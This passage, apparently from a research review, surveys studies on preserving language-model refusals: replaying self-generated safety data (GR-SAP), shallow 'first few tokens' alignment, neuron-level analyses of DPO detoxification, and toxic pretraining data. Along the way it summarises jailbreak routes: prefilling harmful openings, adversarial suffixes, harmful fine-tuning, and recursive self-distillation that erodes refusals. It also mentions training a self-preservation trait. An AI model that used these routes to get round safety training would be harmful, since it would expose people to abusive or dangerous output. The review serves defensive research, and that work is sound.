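It would also need repeated runs. The most extreme case in Fraser and colleagues' results, a spread of 9 points across five seeds, implies a standard deviation of about 4 points. With one run of each version, the standard error of the difference would be about 5.5 points, so only a gap of 11 points or more could be distinguished from variation between runs. Five runs of each would lower that threshold to about 5 points, which is still larger than most of the differences that Hsiung and colleagues and Liu and colleagues found between ways of selecting safety data.

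## Replaying self-generated safety examples during later fine-tuning

Qi et al. and Hsiung et al. found that mixing safety examples into the later training data helps a model keep refusing harmful requests. Researchers call this replay because the model trains on old material again while it learns something new.

The original safety training examples are the obvious ones to replay, but developers seldom publish them, even when they release the model. The model can write substitutes, which have worked well in tests, though for at least one model most of the benefit came from correcting mistakes in its answers before replaying them.

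### How GR-SAP makes its safety examples

Fang, Zhou and Chen describe the main method of this kind in *GR-SAP*. It has five steps:

1. The model writes requests on 38 sensitive subjects, such as theft, hate speech and privacy violations. It writes 512 for each subject, or 19,456 in all.
2. Automatic filters remove near-duplicates, requests that are off the subject, and requests whose wording is unusually predictable or unpredictable.
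3. The model answers the remaining requests.
4. The WildGuard classifier flags the unsafe answers, which typically make up less than 10% of the total.
5. A refusal replaces each unsafe answer. To get it, Fang and colleagues submit the request again with a note that it is harmful and an instruction to refuse.

The finished examples make up 10% of the later training data, and half of them are corrected failures if there are enough. The smallest training set has 7,168 examples, so about 717 are safety examples, and about 358 of those are corrected failures. Producing the data for one model takes about 13 minutes on a single H100 GPU.

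The last step resembles ThinkSafe's instruction to refuse, except that it applies only where the model has failed. Fang and colleagues don't name the model that writes the corrected refusals. If the model being trained writes them, all the text is self-generated, but an outside classifier still selects which answers need correcting.

### Self-generated, public and original safety data

Fang and colleagues fine-tuned four chat models on five harmless tasks: two sets of mathematics problems, two tests of everyday reasoning and a medical exam. They ran each experiment three times. For comparison, they replayed examples from Aegis and BeaverTails, two public safety datasets, in place of the self-generated ones. The table gives harmful-response rates averaged over the five tasks and four safety benchmarks.

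| Safety examples in the later training | OLMo 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen2.5 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before later training | 0.60% | 3.73% | 12.39% | 37.25% |
| None | 0.95% | 6.28% | 16.41% | 45.54% |
| Aegis | 2.53% | 3.62% | 11.78% | 12.81% |
| BeaverTails | 14.01% | 31.60% | 42.21% | 43.42% |
| Original safety data | 0.60% | not public | not public | not public |
| GR-SAP | 0.50% | 0.58% | 10.70% | 13.68% |

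GR-SAP clearly beat Aegis on OLMo 2 and Llama 3. On Qwen2.5 and Mistral the two were about equal, given that results with Aegis varied by about 3 points between runs. OLMo 2 is the only one of the four models whose developers published its safety data, and on it GR-SAP did about as well as the original data, with a difference of one answer in a thousand.

Surprisingly, replaying 717 to 1,024 examples from BeaverTails, a safety dataset, made Llama 3 five times as likely to give a harmful answer as replaying none. Fang and colleagues blame low-quality or noisy examples. They had first removed the answers labeled unsafe, so those can't be the cause. Some labels may be wrong, or too few of the safe answers may be refusals, which may also be a problem with SafeChain.

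BeaverTails still contains useful examples. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on seven tasks with an extra 1% of BeaverTails examples. The average attack success rate was 59.23% when they chose the examples at random, and 13.70% when they chose examples whose answers showed a much stronger sign of refusal in the model's internal activity than the model's own answers did. A poor result with a random sample of human-labelled data is therefore weak evidence against human curation in general.

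WildGuard both picks the answers to correct and judges the final models, so GR-SAP's scores may somewhat overstate safety. Before the later training, a second classifier, Llama-Guard-3, ranked the four models in the same order but put Mistral's rate at 23.60% instead of 37.25%. The later training also used a low peak learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶. In *DataRx*, raising the learning rate from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 2 × 10⁻⁴ damaged safety much more but usually improved accuracy on the new task, which gives developers a reason to choose the higher rate.

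### Correcting failures matters most for Llama 3

Fang and colleagues also tested what each stage of their procedure contributes. The results change how one should read the 0.58% for Llama 3.

| Self-generated examples in the later training | OLMo 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95% | 6.28% |
| Requests and answers as written | 0.55% | 5.91% |
| Requests filtered, all answers kept | 0.57% | 5.99% |
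| Requests filtered, unsafe answers removed | 0.55% | 4.99% |
| Requests filtered, unsafe answers corrected | 0.50% | 0.58% |

Replaying Llama 3's own uncorrected answers during later fine-tuning was hardly better than using no safety data. Removing the unsafe answers, as in ordinary detoxification on self-generated text, helped only a little and left the model less safe than it was before the later fine-tuning. Nearly all the improvement came from replacing the unsafe answers with refusals. Uncorrected answers were enough for OLMo 2, which gave few harmful ones to begin with.

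Once fine-tuning on a new task has begun to change a model, replaying its own unfiltered answers can only pull it back towards its starting point. If the original model would write a cruel joke about a classmate's stutter, replaying its usual answers can preserve that behaviour. Replaying a corrected answer instead teaches it to refuse.

Zhang and colleagues tested more directly whether the requests a model fails on make better safety examples. They gave three models harmful requests from Aegis and separated the ones each model refused from the ones it answered unsafely. They then paired every request with the same one-sentence refusal. When mixed into later training, the requests a model had answered unsafely protected it better than the ones it had refused, and this held for all three models. Who wrote the refusal can't explain the difference, because every request had the same one.

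### Preserving faults or adding refusals

Requests that a model already refuses can also be useful safety examples. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) replayed harmful requests that the original model already refused and no other harmful requests, yet one version became far safer than the original. They trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B chat models with LoRA on three tasks in a row: writing code, summarising German news and answering science questions. To the 5,000 examples for each task, they added 350 harmful requests and 150 harmless ones worded like jailbreaks, all from WildJailbreak.

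They used these 500 examples in two ways. One was ordinary training on the answers supplied with the dataset. The other trained the model to reproduce the original model's logits, its raw scores for every possible next token, at each point in those answers. This second method is close to self-generated replay because its training target is the original model's predictions. The table gives averages over three task orders. ASR is measured on 240 plain harmful requests, and over-refusal on 500 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

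| Version | Mistral: ASR | Mistral: over-refusal | Llama: ASR | Llama: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| No replay | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Supplied answers | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Original model's logits | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| Both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

Matching the logits kept each model close to its original behavior, including its faults. Mistral still complied with nearly half of the harmful requests, and Llama still refused three quarters of the harmless ones. Training on the supplied answers nearly eliminated compliance with harmful requests, but Mistral then refused five times as many harmless requests as before.

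Together with *GR-SAP*'s ablation, this suggests that replay makes a model safer than it was only when the replayed answers differ from what the model would have generated. These answers can be refusals from another source or corrected versions of the model's own failures. A model's own unchanged answers are best suited to preserving behaviour that was already good.

Fang and colleagues tested GR-SAP for harmful answers and task accuracy but not for over-refusal, and accuracy is a poor substitute. In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiment, Mistral's coding score stayed between 53.2 and 54.1 with every method, while over-refusal ranged from 3.9% to 66.4%. Some of GR-SAP's corrections may well teach needless refusals. For example, one of Llama 3's self-written requests asked for a vivid murder scene for a crime novel. Llama 3 agreed to write it, and Fang and colleagues cite this as an example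 of harmful output.

Including harmless examples can reduce over-refusal. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado replayed equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests on Mistral, over-refusal fell by 11 to 15 points and the attack success rate (ASR) rose by 1 to 6 points in the two task orders they tried. Gupta and colleagues saw a similar trade-off when they mixed harmless jailbreak-style prompts into safety training.

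### When more replay makes a model less safe

Fang and colleagues varied the share of safety examples in the training data from 0% to 30% and usually found that 10% was best. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan's simplified model of forgetting suggests instead that a larger share should give better protection, because the weight on the old behaviour ends up equal to its share of the training data.

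After training on school mathematics, Llama 3's harmful-response rate on WildJailbreak was 0.86% when replayed safety examples had a 10% share of the data, but rose to 8.07% as that share approached 30%. After training on competition mathematics, the rate rose from 0.62% to 4.54%. Both higher rates are still below the 22.88% reached without replay during school mathematics training.

Fang and colleagues think that too much self-generated data adds noise that makes safe and unsafe requests harder to tell apart. There may also be too few corrected refusals. With 7,168 training examples, a 30% share needs about 1,075 of them to keep the even split. The filters first remove at least a tenth of the model's 19,456 requests, and typically fewer than a tenth of its answers are unsafe, so there might not be enough. Uncorrected answers would then fill the gap. This would more easily explain why a larger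 share stops helping than why it does harm, unless some of the uncorrected answers are unsafe ones that WildGuard missed.

### What the theory guarantees

Fang and colleagues support their method with two theorems. The first measures how far the self-generated examples are from the original safety data, using KL divergence. If D_s is the distribution of original requests, D̂ that of self-generated requests, μ_s that of original answers and P that of the model's answers, the divergence splits into two parts:

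$$
\mathrm{KL}(\text{original}\,\|\,\text{self-generated}) = \mathrm{KL}(D_s\,\|\,\hat D) + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_s}\bigl[\mathrm{KL}(\mu_s(\cdot\,|\,x)\,\|\,P(\cdot\,|\,x))\bigr]
$$

The first part is the difference between the requests. The second part is how far the model's answers are from the original answers to the same requests, and this distance should be small if the original safety training worked well.

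The second theorem comes from Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*. It concerns how much worse the fine-tuned model predicts the original safety answers than a perfect model of them would. This gap has an upper limit that falls as the safety examples get more weight relative to the task, and rises as the replayed requests and answers differ more from the original ones. The proof makes three assumptions:

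- The logarithm of the probability of any answer stays within a fixed distance C of zero.
- The model is able to reproduce the original safety answers, the replayed answers and the task answers exactly.
- Training finds the best possible solution for the mixture of safety and task data.

Real fine-tuning is too short to meet the third condition. The limit is also too loose to guarantee anything at the shares used in practice. Its first term is 2C/λ, where λ is the ratio of safety examples to task examples. With a 10% share of safety examples, λ is 1/9 and the term is 18C. The first assumption already keeps the gap below C, and the theorem can't improve on that unless λ exceeds 2, when safety examples make up more than two thirds of the data. The theorem also can't explain why 30% was worse than 10%, since the only term that depends on the share gets smaller as the share grows.

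Fang and colleagues argue that both parts of the divergence are small. They checked this on OLMo 2 with MAUVE, which scores the similarity of two collections of text from 0 to 1. GR-SAP's requests scored 0.455 against the original ones, and its answers scored 0.646. Three public datasets averaged 0.293 for requests and 0.244 for answers. The self-generated data is the closest, but 0.455 is still well below 1. The theorems also apply to answers the model gives without special instructions, whereas the corrected refusals come from the model, if at all, only when it is told to refuse. The theory therefore applies best to the uncorrected version, which barely helped Llama 3.

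An experiment by Chen, Shen and colleagues suggests that replayed answers preserve earlier training better when they resemble the original ones. They trained Llama-2-7B on instructions answered by GPT-4, then fine-tuned it on other data while replaying a second set of instructions. Replay preserved the original behaviour better when GPT-4 had also answered the second set than when an older OpenAI model had. They used general instructions and measured prediction loss, so the result doesn't show how well refusals survive.

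Replaying self-generated examples may give self-generated detoxification a small advantage. A model can probably reproduce refusals it wrote itself more closely than refusals written by people, so its later answers would be a better substitute for the original data. Nobody seems to have tested this.

### Rewriting the new data in the model's own words

Unlike replay, an earlier method changes the new task data and adds no safety examples. In *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024) showed the model each task with the dataset's answer and had it write its own version of that answer. For mathematics problems, they kept the original answer if the model's version reached a different result. They then fine-tuned the model on these answers.

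Before fine-tuning, Llama-2-7B-chat gave safe answers to 99.8% of harmful AdvBench requests as written, and to 88.9% when fixed adversarial suffixes were added.

| Later training data | Plain requests: original answers | Plain requests: rewritten | With suffixes: original answers | With suffixes: rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 86.5% safe | 96.2% safe | 52.7% safe | 86.2% safe |
| Dolly | 81.7% | 96.4% | 26.5% | 72.7% |
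| LIMA | 81.4% | 94.4% | 58.1% | 78.1% |
| OpenHermes | 91.5% | 96.0% | 61.5% | 87.5% |
| School mathematics | 82.1% | 87.1% | 54.8% | 65.6% |

Rewriting helped in every case, most of all for Dolly, which has human-written answers. As Yang and colleagues increased the share of rewritten answers, safety improved and the weights moved less from their starting values. This is good evidence that new data weakens a model's refusals less when it is in the model's own words, and it agrees with Fraser and colleagues' later results. The experiment doesn't show that refusals learned from self-generated data last longer, because every version began with the same safety training.

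The measure may exaggerate the benefit. Yang and colleagues used keyword matching to judge whether answers were safe or harmful, so a model that kept its original style might use the expected refusal phrases more often than one that had learned Dolly's style. They also used suffixes fixed in advance and left other kinds of jailbreak to future work.

More recent methods use self-distillation on answers that the model writes throughout training. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) applies this to new tasks and gives the teacher example answers as extra material. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to safety training and gives the teacher safety guidance instead. With equal amounts of data, fresh answers gave a better balance of safety and reasoning than a fixed set of self-generated answers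 or an outside teacher. The advantage also held against jailbreaks that adapted to the model.

Repeated self-training adds a risk if each new version becomes the teacher for the next. Abdel Sadek (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, found that a model that initially refused harmful requests could stop refusing them over successive rounds, even when the prompts and feedback were harmless. An automated search had chosen those prompts to produce this effect, so it may be rare in ordinary use. Still, a developer who adapts a model many times would be wise to generate the safety examples from one trusted version. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado similarly used the original model's logits through all three tasks.

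### Who controls the later training

Replay protects a model only if whoever does the later training includes the safety examples. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) studies a setting where this is realistic, in which a provider does both the safety training and the later fine-tuning, while a customer only uploads data. The provider can therefore add safety examples even if the customer's data is harmful. The paper adapts six methods from research on continual learning and tests them on three tasks and three model families. These methods gave lower attack success rates than ordinary fine-tuning, both with harmless data and with some harmful examples mixed in. The best one trained the model to match the safe model's logits on stored refusals, as in Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's second method.

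Anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model without the safety examples, just as they can skip Li and colleagues' protective measures. Llama 3's rate of 0.58% with GR-SAP therefore applies when the developer is trying to keep the model safe, and is not evidence that its refusals would survive an attack.

To test that, researchers could take the Llama 3 versions fine-tuned with and without GR-SAP and train both on harmful examples with no replay. The version with GR-SAP would start out safer, so they would have to measure how quickly each version's refusal rate fell.

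## Evidence from inside detoxified models

How quickly refusals fade may depend on whether detoxification removes a model's ability to write toxic text or only makes the model less likely to use it. Studies of model internals mostly support the second possibility. The findings are similar for models trained on their own text and models trained on text from elsewhere, although hardly any studies have compared the two directly.

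### Toxic directions in GPT-2

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked for the parts of GPT-2 Medium that produce toxic words. As a model reads, it keeps a long list of numbers for each token, called the hidden state, and each layer updates it. Part of the update comes from thousands of neurons. If x is the hidden state, the neurons in one layer together add:

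$$
\sum_i a(k_i \cdot x)\, v_i
$$

Neuron i becomes active when x points in roughly the same direction as its key vector k_i, and the function a turns that match into a level of activity. The neuron then adds its value vector v_i, which makes some next words more likely and others less likely.

To find the neurons that promote toxic words, Lee and colleagues first trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's hidden state whether a comment is toxic. It correctly classified 94% of held-out comments from the human-labelled Jigsaw set. The probe defines a direction in hidden-state space, and they selected the 128 value vectors closest to that direction. The top ones mostly promoted swearwords, insults and sexual terms.

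A probe's accuracy shows that the hidden state contains information about toxicity, but the model might not use that information when it writes. Lee and colleagues tested this by subtracting the probe's direction from the hidden state while GPT-2 generated text. On 1,199 prompts that tend to draw extremely toxic continuations, the toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.245. Because they changed only this direction, the result shows that the direction helps cause toxic output.

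The researchers then detoxified GPT-2 with DPO, using 24,576 training pairs that the model generated itself. In each pair, the chosen text was its ordinary continuation of a Wikipedia sentence, and the rejected text was a continuation generated while the probe steered the model towards toxicity. The data still depended indirectly on human labels, which were used to train the probe. After DPO, the toxicity score was 0.208.

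DPO barely changed the weights. Every set had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its earlier version, and the toxic value vectors were still there. But many tiny changes in earlier layers added up to a shift in the hidden state, which activated the toxic neurons less. Making those neurons easier to activate, with no further training, returned the toxicity score to 0.458. DPO had left the model able to write toxic text but made it less likely to do so.

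Lee and colleagues suspect that the changes were so small because DPO discourages a model from moving far from its reference copy. DPO does this whether the training pairs were written by the model itself or came from another source.

### How much the toxic neurons explain

The toxic neurons became less active as the model became less toxic, but that doesn't show that the first change caused the second. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested for causation with activation patching. They took an untreated model, set selected neurons to their average activity after DPO, changed nothing else and measured toxicity again. If the toxic neurons' lower activity were the main cause of the improvement, this should have reproduced most of it.

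The test covered four models and used the 256 neurons whose value vectors were closest to a toxicity probe. The scores come from the Detoxify classifier, so they are not comparable with those of Lee and colleagues.

| Model | Toxicity before DPO | Toxicity after DPO | Share of the drop from patching 256 toxic neurons | Share from patching four larger groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 24% | 121% |
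| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 3% | 85% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 2% | 94% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 16% | 117% |

The toxic neurons account for at most a quarter of DPO's effect on toxicity. The rest comes from slight changes in activity across the whole network. After DPO, a little over half of all neurons pushed the hidden state less towards toxicity than before and the others pushed it more, so the net push towards toxicity fell slightly in each layer.

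Yang and colleagues sorted the helpful half of the neurons into four groups, according to whether a neuron's value vector points towards or away from toxicity and whether its activity was above or below zero before DPO. Patching all four groups reproduced most of the drop in toxicity or exceeded it. This result is less impressive than it looks, because they chose only neurons that had moved away from toxicity and left out those that had moved towards it.

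Yang and colleagues also ran a stronger test, which used no information from the DPO-trained models. They changed the activity of 55% of the neurons by 1% each, in the direction that should reduce toxicity according to the probe. This lowered toxicity at least as much as DPO in all four models, but it also made continuations of Wikipedia sentences match the originals less well. Llama's score on that measure fell from 0.225 to 0.196, whereas DPO lowered it to 0.221.

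These results change the explanation of how DPO works, but they don't show that DPO removes anything. Making the toxic neurons more active can bring back toxic text even if quieting them is only a small part of what DPO does. Yang and colleagues suggest that a small disturbance anywhere in the network could reactivate toxicity, but they did not test this with jailbreak prompts or further fine-tuning. They also represented toxicity as a single direction. When they tried three directions in GPT-2, many neurons reduced toxicity along one and increased it along another.

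GPT-2, Llama, Gemma and Mistral all trained on pairs that Lee and colleagues had made with GPT-2, so the data was self-generated only for GPT-2. In all four models, DPO left the value vectors almost unchanged (cosine similarity 0.99) and cut toxicity by a half to three fifths. Detoxifying a model on another model's text can therefore also leave its toxic components in place.

### The first few words of an answer

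For chat models, the main evidence is about where in an answer safety training has its effect. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their pretrained versions. Neither developer has published its full safety data, so the mix of human-written and model-written answers is unknown.

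Qi and colleagues paired 330 harmful requests with harmful answers from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that no longer refused. They gave each request x and the first t − 1 tokens of its harmful answer y to both versions of a model, and compared the predictions for the next token:

$$
D_t = \mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi_{\mathrm{chat}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\bigr)
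$$

The divergence was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that. Once a harmful answer is under way, the chat model continues it much as the pretrained model would.

Two interventions showed that the first few words of an answer strongly affect whether the model complies with a harmful request. The pretrained Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when its answer had to start with a short apology and refusal. For the pretrained Gemma, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Llama-2-7B-Chat refused almost every request as written, but complied with 42.1% when its answer had to start with the first five tokens of a harmful answer.

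Qi and colleagues explain the weakness by splitting the probability of a harmful answer h into two factors:

$$
\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x)\;\pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)
$$

Suppose a model asked for a cruel joke about a classmate's stutter starts writing it 90% of the time and always finishes once it has started. Training could cut the chance of starting to 0.1% and leave the chance of finishing at 100%. The model would then pass almost any test that uses plain requests, but it would still write the joke if anything got it past the first word.

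This could explain both kinds of failure. Many automated jailbreaks search for prompts that make the model likely to begin its response by agreeing, which raises the first factor. Harmful fine-tuning also mainly affects the start of the response. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the first few tokens produced the largest gradients, and attack success rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six updates.

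Fine-tuning on harmless data may weaken refusals in a similar way. Chat models learn to start ordinary answers with a friendly phrase, but answers in task datasets often omit it. The first updates therefore change the model's openings sharply and may disturb its refusals too. When fine-tuning on SAMSum, a dataset of chat summaries, attack success reached 22.1% after ten updates and only 25.5% after more than 600. This timing fits the explanation but doesn't prove it.

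Qi and colleagues provide better evidence by changing the fine-tuning loss to strongly limit how far the model's predictions for the first five tokens could move, with only a weak limit on later tokens. After training on harmful examples, attack success was 4.6%, compared with 88.9% for ordinary fine-tuning. When they applied the weak limit to every token, it was 86.2%, so nearly all of the reduction came from protecting the first five.

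The results with harmless data are less convincing because the new method also raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten updates. That step alone reduced attack success after fine-tuning on SAMSum from 23.4% to 3.8%, close to the full method's 3.2%. Like replay, the method works only if the person doing the fine-tuning chooses to use it.

### Why either data source can be shallow

According to Qi and colleagues, human-written and self-generated data both lack answers that begin harmfully and then refuse. People who write example answers have no reason to start helping with a crime and then refuse. Reinforcement learning uses the model's own answers, but a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces the harmful openings it would need to practice recovering from. In detoxification on self-generated text, a safety filter might well discard such answers even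 if the model did write them.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) formalizes the problem, starting from language models' tendency to continue what they have begun. Under that condition, the gradients of both SFT and DPO are concentrated on the early tokens, and later predictions stay close to those of the pretrained model. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also attributes shallow training to this concentration of gradients.

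This argument applies whether the model or a person wrote the refusals. Human-written refusals in an unfamiliar style might give the model more to learn in later tokens, but those tokens would still follow a refusal, so they would not teach the model what to do halfway through a harmful answer.

### Making refusals reach further

To fill the gap, Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on recovery examples, in which an answer starts with harmful text and then switches to a refusal. They used 256 harmful requests, mostly from an existing collection. The chat model wrote the refusals, and a copy with its safety training undone wrote the harmful openings, which were up to 100 tokens long. Half of the training cases had no harmful opening, only an ordinary refusal. They also trained the model on its own answers to harmless instructions to keep it useful.

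All the answers were therefore self-generated. The table gives attack success rates for the original chat model and the one with recovery training.

| Test | Original | Recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Searched suffix, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Worst answer across many sampling settings | 84.3% | 1.0% |
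| After fine-tuning on SAMSum | 23.4% | 2.1% |
| After fine-tuning on database queries | 15.4% | 3.8% |
| After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 55.2% |

Qi and colleagues ran a new suffix search against each model, so the third row is a fair test of resistance to an attacker who adapts. As they intended, the divergence from the pretrained model also grew in later tokens. Helpfulness declined slightly, with the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model falling from 51.8% to 49.5%.

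These results count strongly against the idea that self-generated refusals are inherently fragile. Training a model on its own text made it harder to jailbreak and its refusals more durable under harmless fine-tuning, though harmful fine-tuning still broke more than half of them. The baseline was the original model with no extra training, so some of the improvement could come from additional safety training in general rather than from the harmful openings. STAR-S relies on a similar idea, making reasoning models continue from flawed reasoning and correct it.

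Other methods extend the effect without recovery examples. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) applies DPO to preference pairs in stages. Averaged over three models, this suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO at positions 20 to 100 of an answer. The models also better resisted attacks that supplied the opening words of the answer.

*ShallowDefend* (2026) has the model assess a conversation and commit to a decision before it replies. The trained model then diverges from the untrained one throughout the assessment, most strongly near the decision. Overwriting the decision could make the reply safer or less safe, which shows that the decision controls the reply. An attacker who could change the decision would presumably still benefit, although training also made replies safer after a wrong decision.

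A model may also hold information about harm that it does not act on. In *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), researchers stop partway through a harmful answer and insert the marker that normally opens an assistant's turn. The paper reports that the hidden state at this marker separates harmful from harmless text much more clearly than the hidden state at the last generated token, and that the separation improves as the answer gets longer. Like any probe result, this shows that the model has the information but does not show that it uses it.

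Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* that ordinary safety training made attacks on reasoning models less successful without reliably improving the models' ability to judge whether an answer was safe. One model got worse at it. They instead trained models only to judge their own answers, using critiques by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The models then gave safer answers, including to unfamiliar jailbreaks. Because the training combined the models' own answers with Claude's critiques, the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two.

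### Toxic text in pretraining

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* that some toxic text in pretraining can make later detoxification work better. Keeping toxic text out of pretraining may therefore not be the better solution, even if detoxification hides a model's toxic ability instead of removing it.

Their reasoning is that a model has more concepts to represent than it has dimensions in its hidden state, so the directions for different concepts overlap. They define the entanglement of concept i as its largest overlap with any other:

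$$
E_i = \max_{j \neq i} \lvert u_i \cdot u_j \rvert
$$

Here u_i is the unit-length direction for concept i. If toxicity is rare in the training text, its direction may overlap heavily with those of unrelated concepts, in which case suppressing toxicity will damage them too. In a toy model with 12 features and 4 dimensions, a rare feature became much less entangled as Li and colleagues added more examples of it.

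They then pretrained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. Each version was trained on the same amount of filtered web text, plus posts from the abusive forum 4chan that made up between 0% and 25% of the total. Probes for toxicity were about one percentage point more accurate on average in the 25% version than in the version with no 4chan posts, and more parts of the 25% version's network had very accurate probes.

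A share of about 10% worked best for detoxification. The table compares that version with the clean one on ToxiGen prompts, with toxicity on a scale from 0 to 100. Steering shifts the model's internal activity away from toxicity as it writes. Loss measures how badly the model predicts ordinary web text.

| Detoxification | Toxicity: clean | Toxicity: 10% 4chan | Loss: clean | Loss: 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
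| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| SFT | 39.3 | 37.6 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

The version trained on 4chan text was more toxic than the other version before detoxification but less toxic afterward, whichever method was used. With DPO and weak steering, the improvement was large and loss barely increased. The SFT and DPO data came from existing general-purpose datasets, not from text the model had generated.

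Li and colleagues controlled the pretraining data, so they can attribute the difference to the added posts. Their evidence for their explanation is weaker, because they didn't change entanglement alone in Olmo-1B and test whether detoxification improved.

They also searched for adversarial prompts that would make the model answer 200 harmful requests from AdvBench. Without steering, the attack succeeded 80% of the time against the clean version and 82% against the 4chan version. With strong steering, the rates were 46% and 38.5%. That 7.5-point gap is only about 1.5 standard errors, so it could be chance. The strongly steered 4chan version also wrote worse text, with a perplexity of about 25 compared with 18 for the clean one, which could itself have made its answers less harmful.

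Steering made a much bigger difference than the toxic data did. Li and colleagues did not run the attack on the SFT and DPO versions, or fine-tune any detoxified version again. Their work is only indirect evidence about self-generated data, because filtering that data happens after pretraining, when the model already has its concept of toxicity.

### Own answers and curated answers from the inside

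The closest comparison of how curated and self-generated data affect a model internally is a short preliminary study of how much a model relies on different parts of its prompt. In *Let the Models Respond*, Scalena, Sarti and colleagues (2023) detoxified two chat models, RedPajama 3B and Falcon 7B, in two ways. They used fine-tuning on DIALOCONAN, a set of dialogues countering hate speech that people and language models built together, and reinforcement learning, in which a hate-speech classifier scored the model's own replies.

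Both methods reduced toxicity by similar amounts. On toxic openings, RedPajama's share of toxic replies fell from 13% to 9% with fine-tuning and to 10% with reinforcement learning. Falcon's fell from 10% to 8% with either method.

Scalena and colleagues then used gradients to estimate how much each prompt token influenced the reply, scaled the estimates to add up to 1, and calculated their entropy:

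$$
H = -\sum_i s_i \ln s_i
$$

Entropy is high when the influence s_i is spread evenly across tokens. A four-token prompt has an entropy of 1.39 if all the tokens have equal influence, and 0.17 if one token has 97% of the influence and the others have 1% each. Fine-tuning on the curated dialogues made influence more even, while reinforcement learning hardly changed how evenly it was spread.

Models with similar toxicity scores can therefore differ in how they changed internally, and the model trained on its own replies changed less. But the training method differed as well as the data, so either could be responsible. The estimates also describe only what the model appears to rely on, and no experiment changed the prompt to confirm them. It is also unclear which pattern is safer. Relying on a few words may cause a model to miss a harmful request in unusual wording, but relying on everything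 in the prompt may make it easier to distract with extra text.

Other comparisons address only part of the question. *Safe in Its Own Words* did not include human-written text, and the classifier results in *More is Less* apply to the training answers, not to what DPO changed inside the model.

*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) controls content better than any of these, though it measures behaviour and not internals. It trained for two traits, self-preservation and concern for animal welfare, using examples with the same content worded by either the student model or a teacher. Examples in the student's words preserved more of its accuracy on difficult science questions, but examples in the teacher's words produced stronger traits. If refusal behaves like these traits, training a model on its own wording would disturb its abilities less but teach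 it to refuse less firmly, so developers might need more examples to get the same effect.
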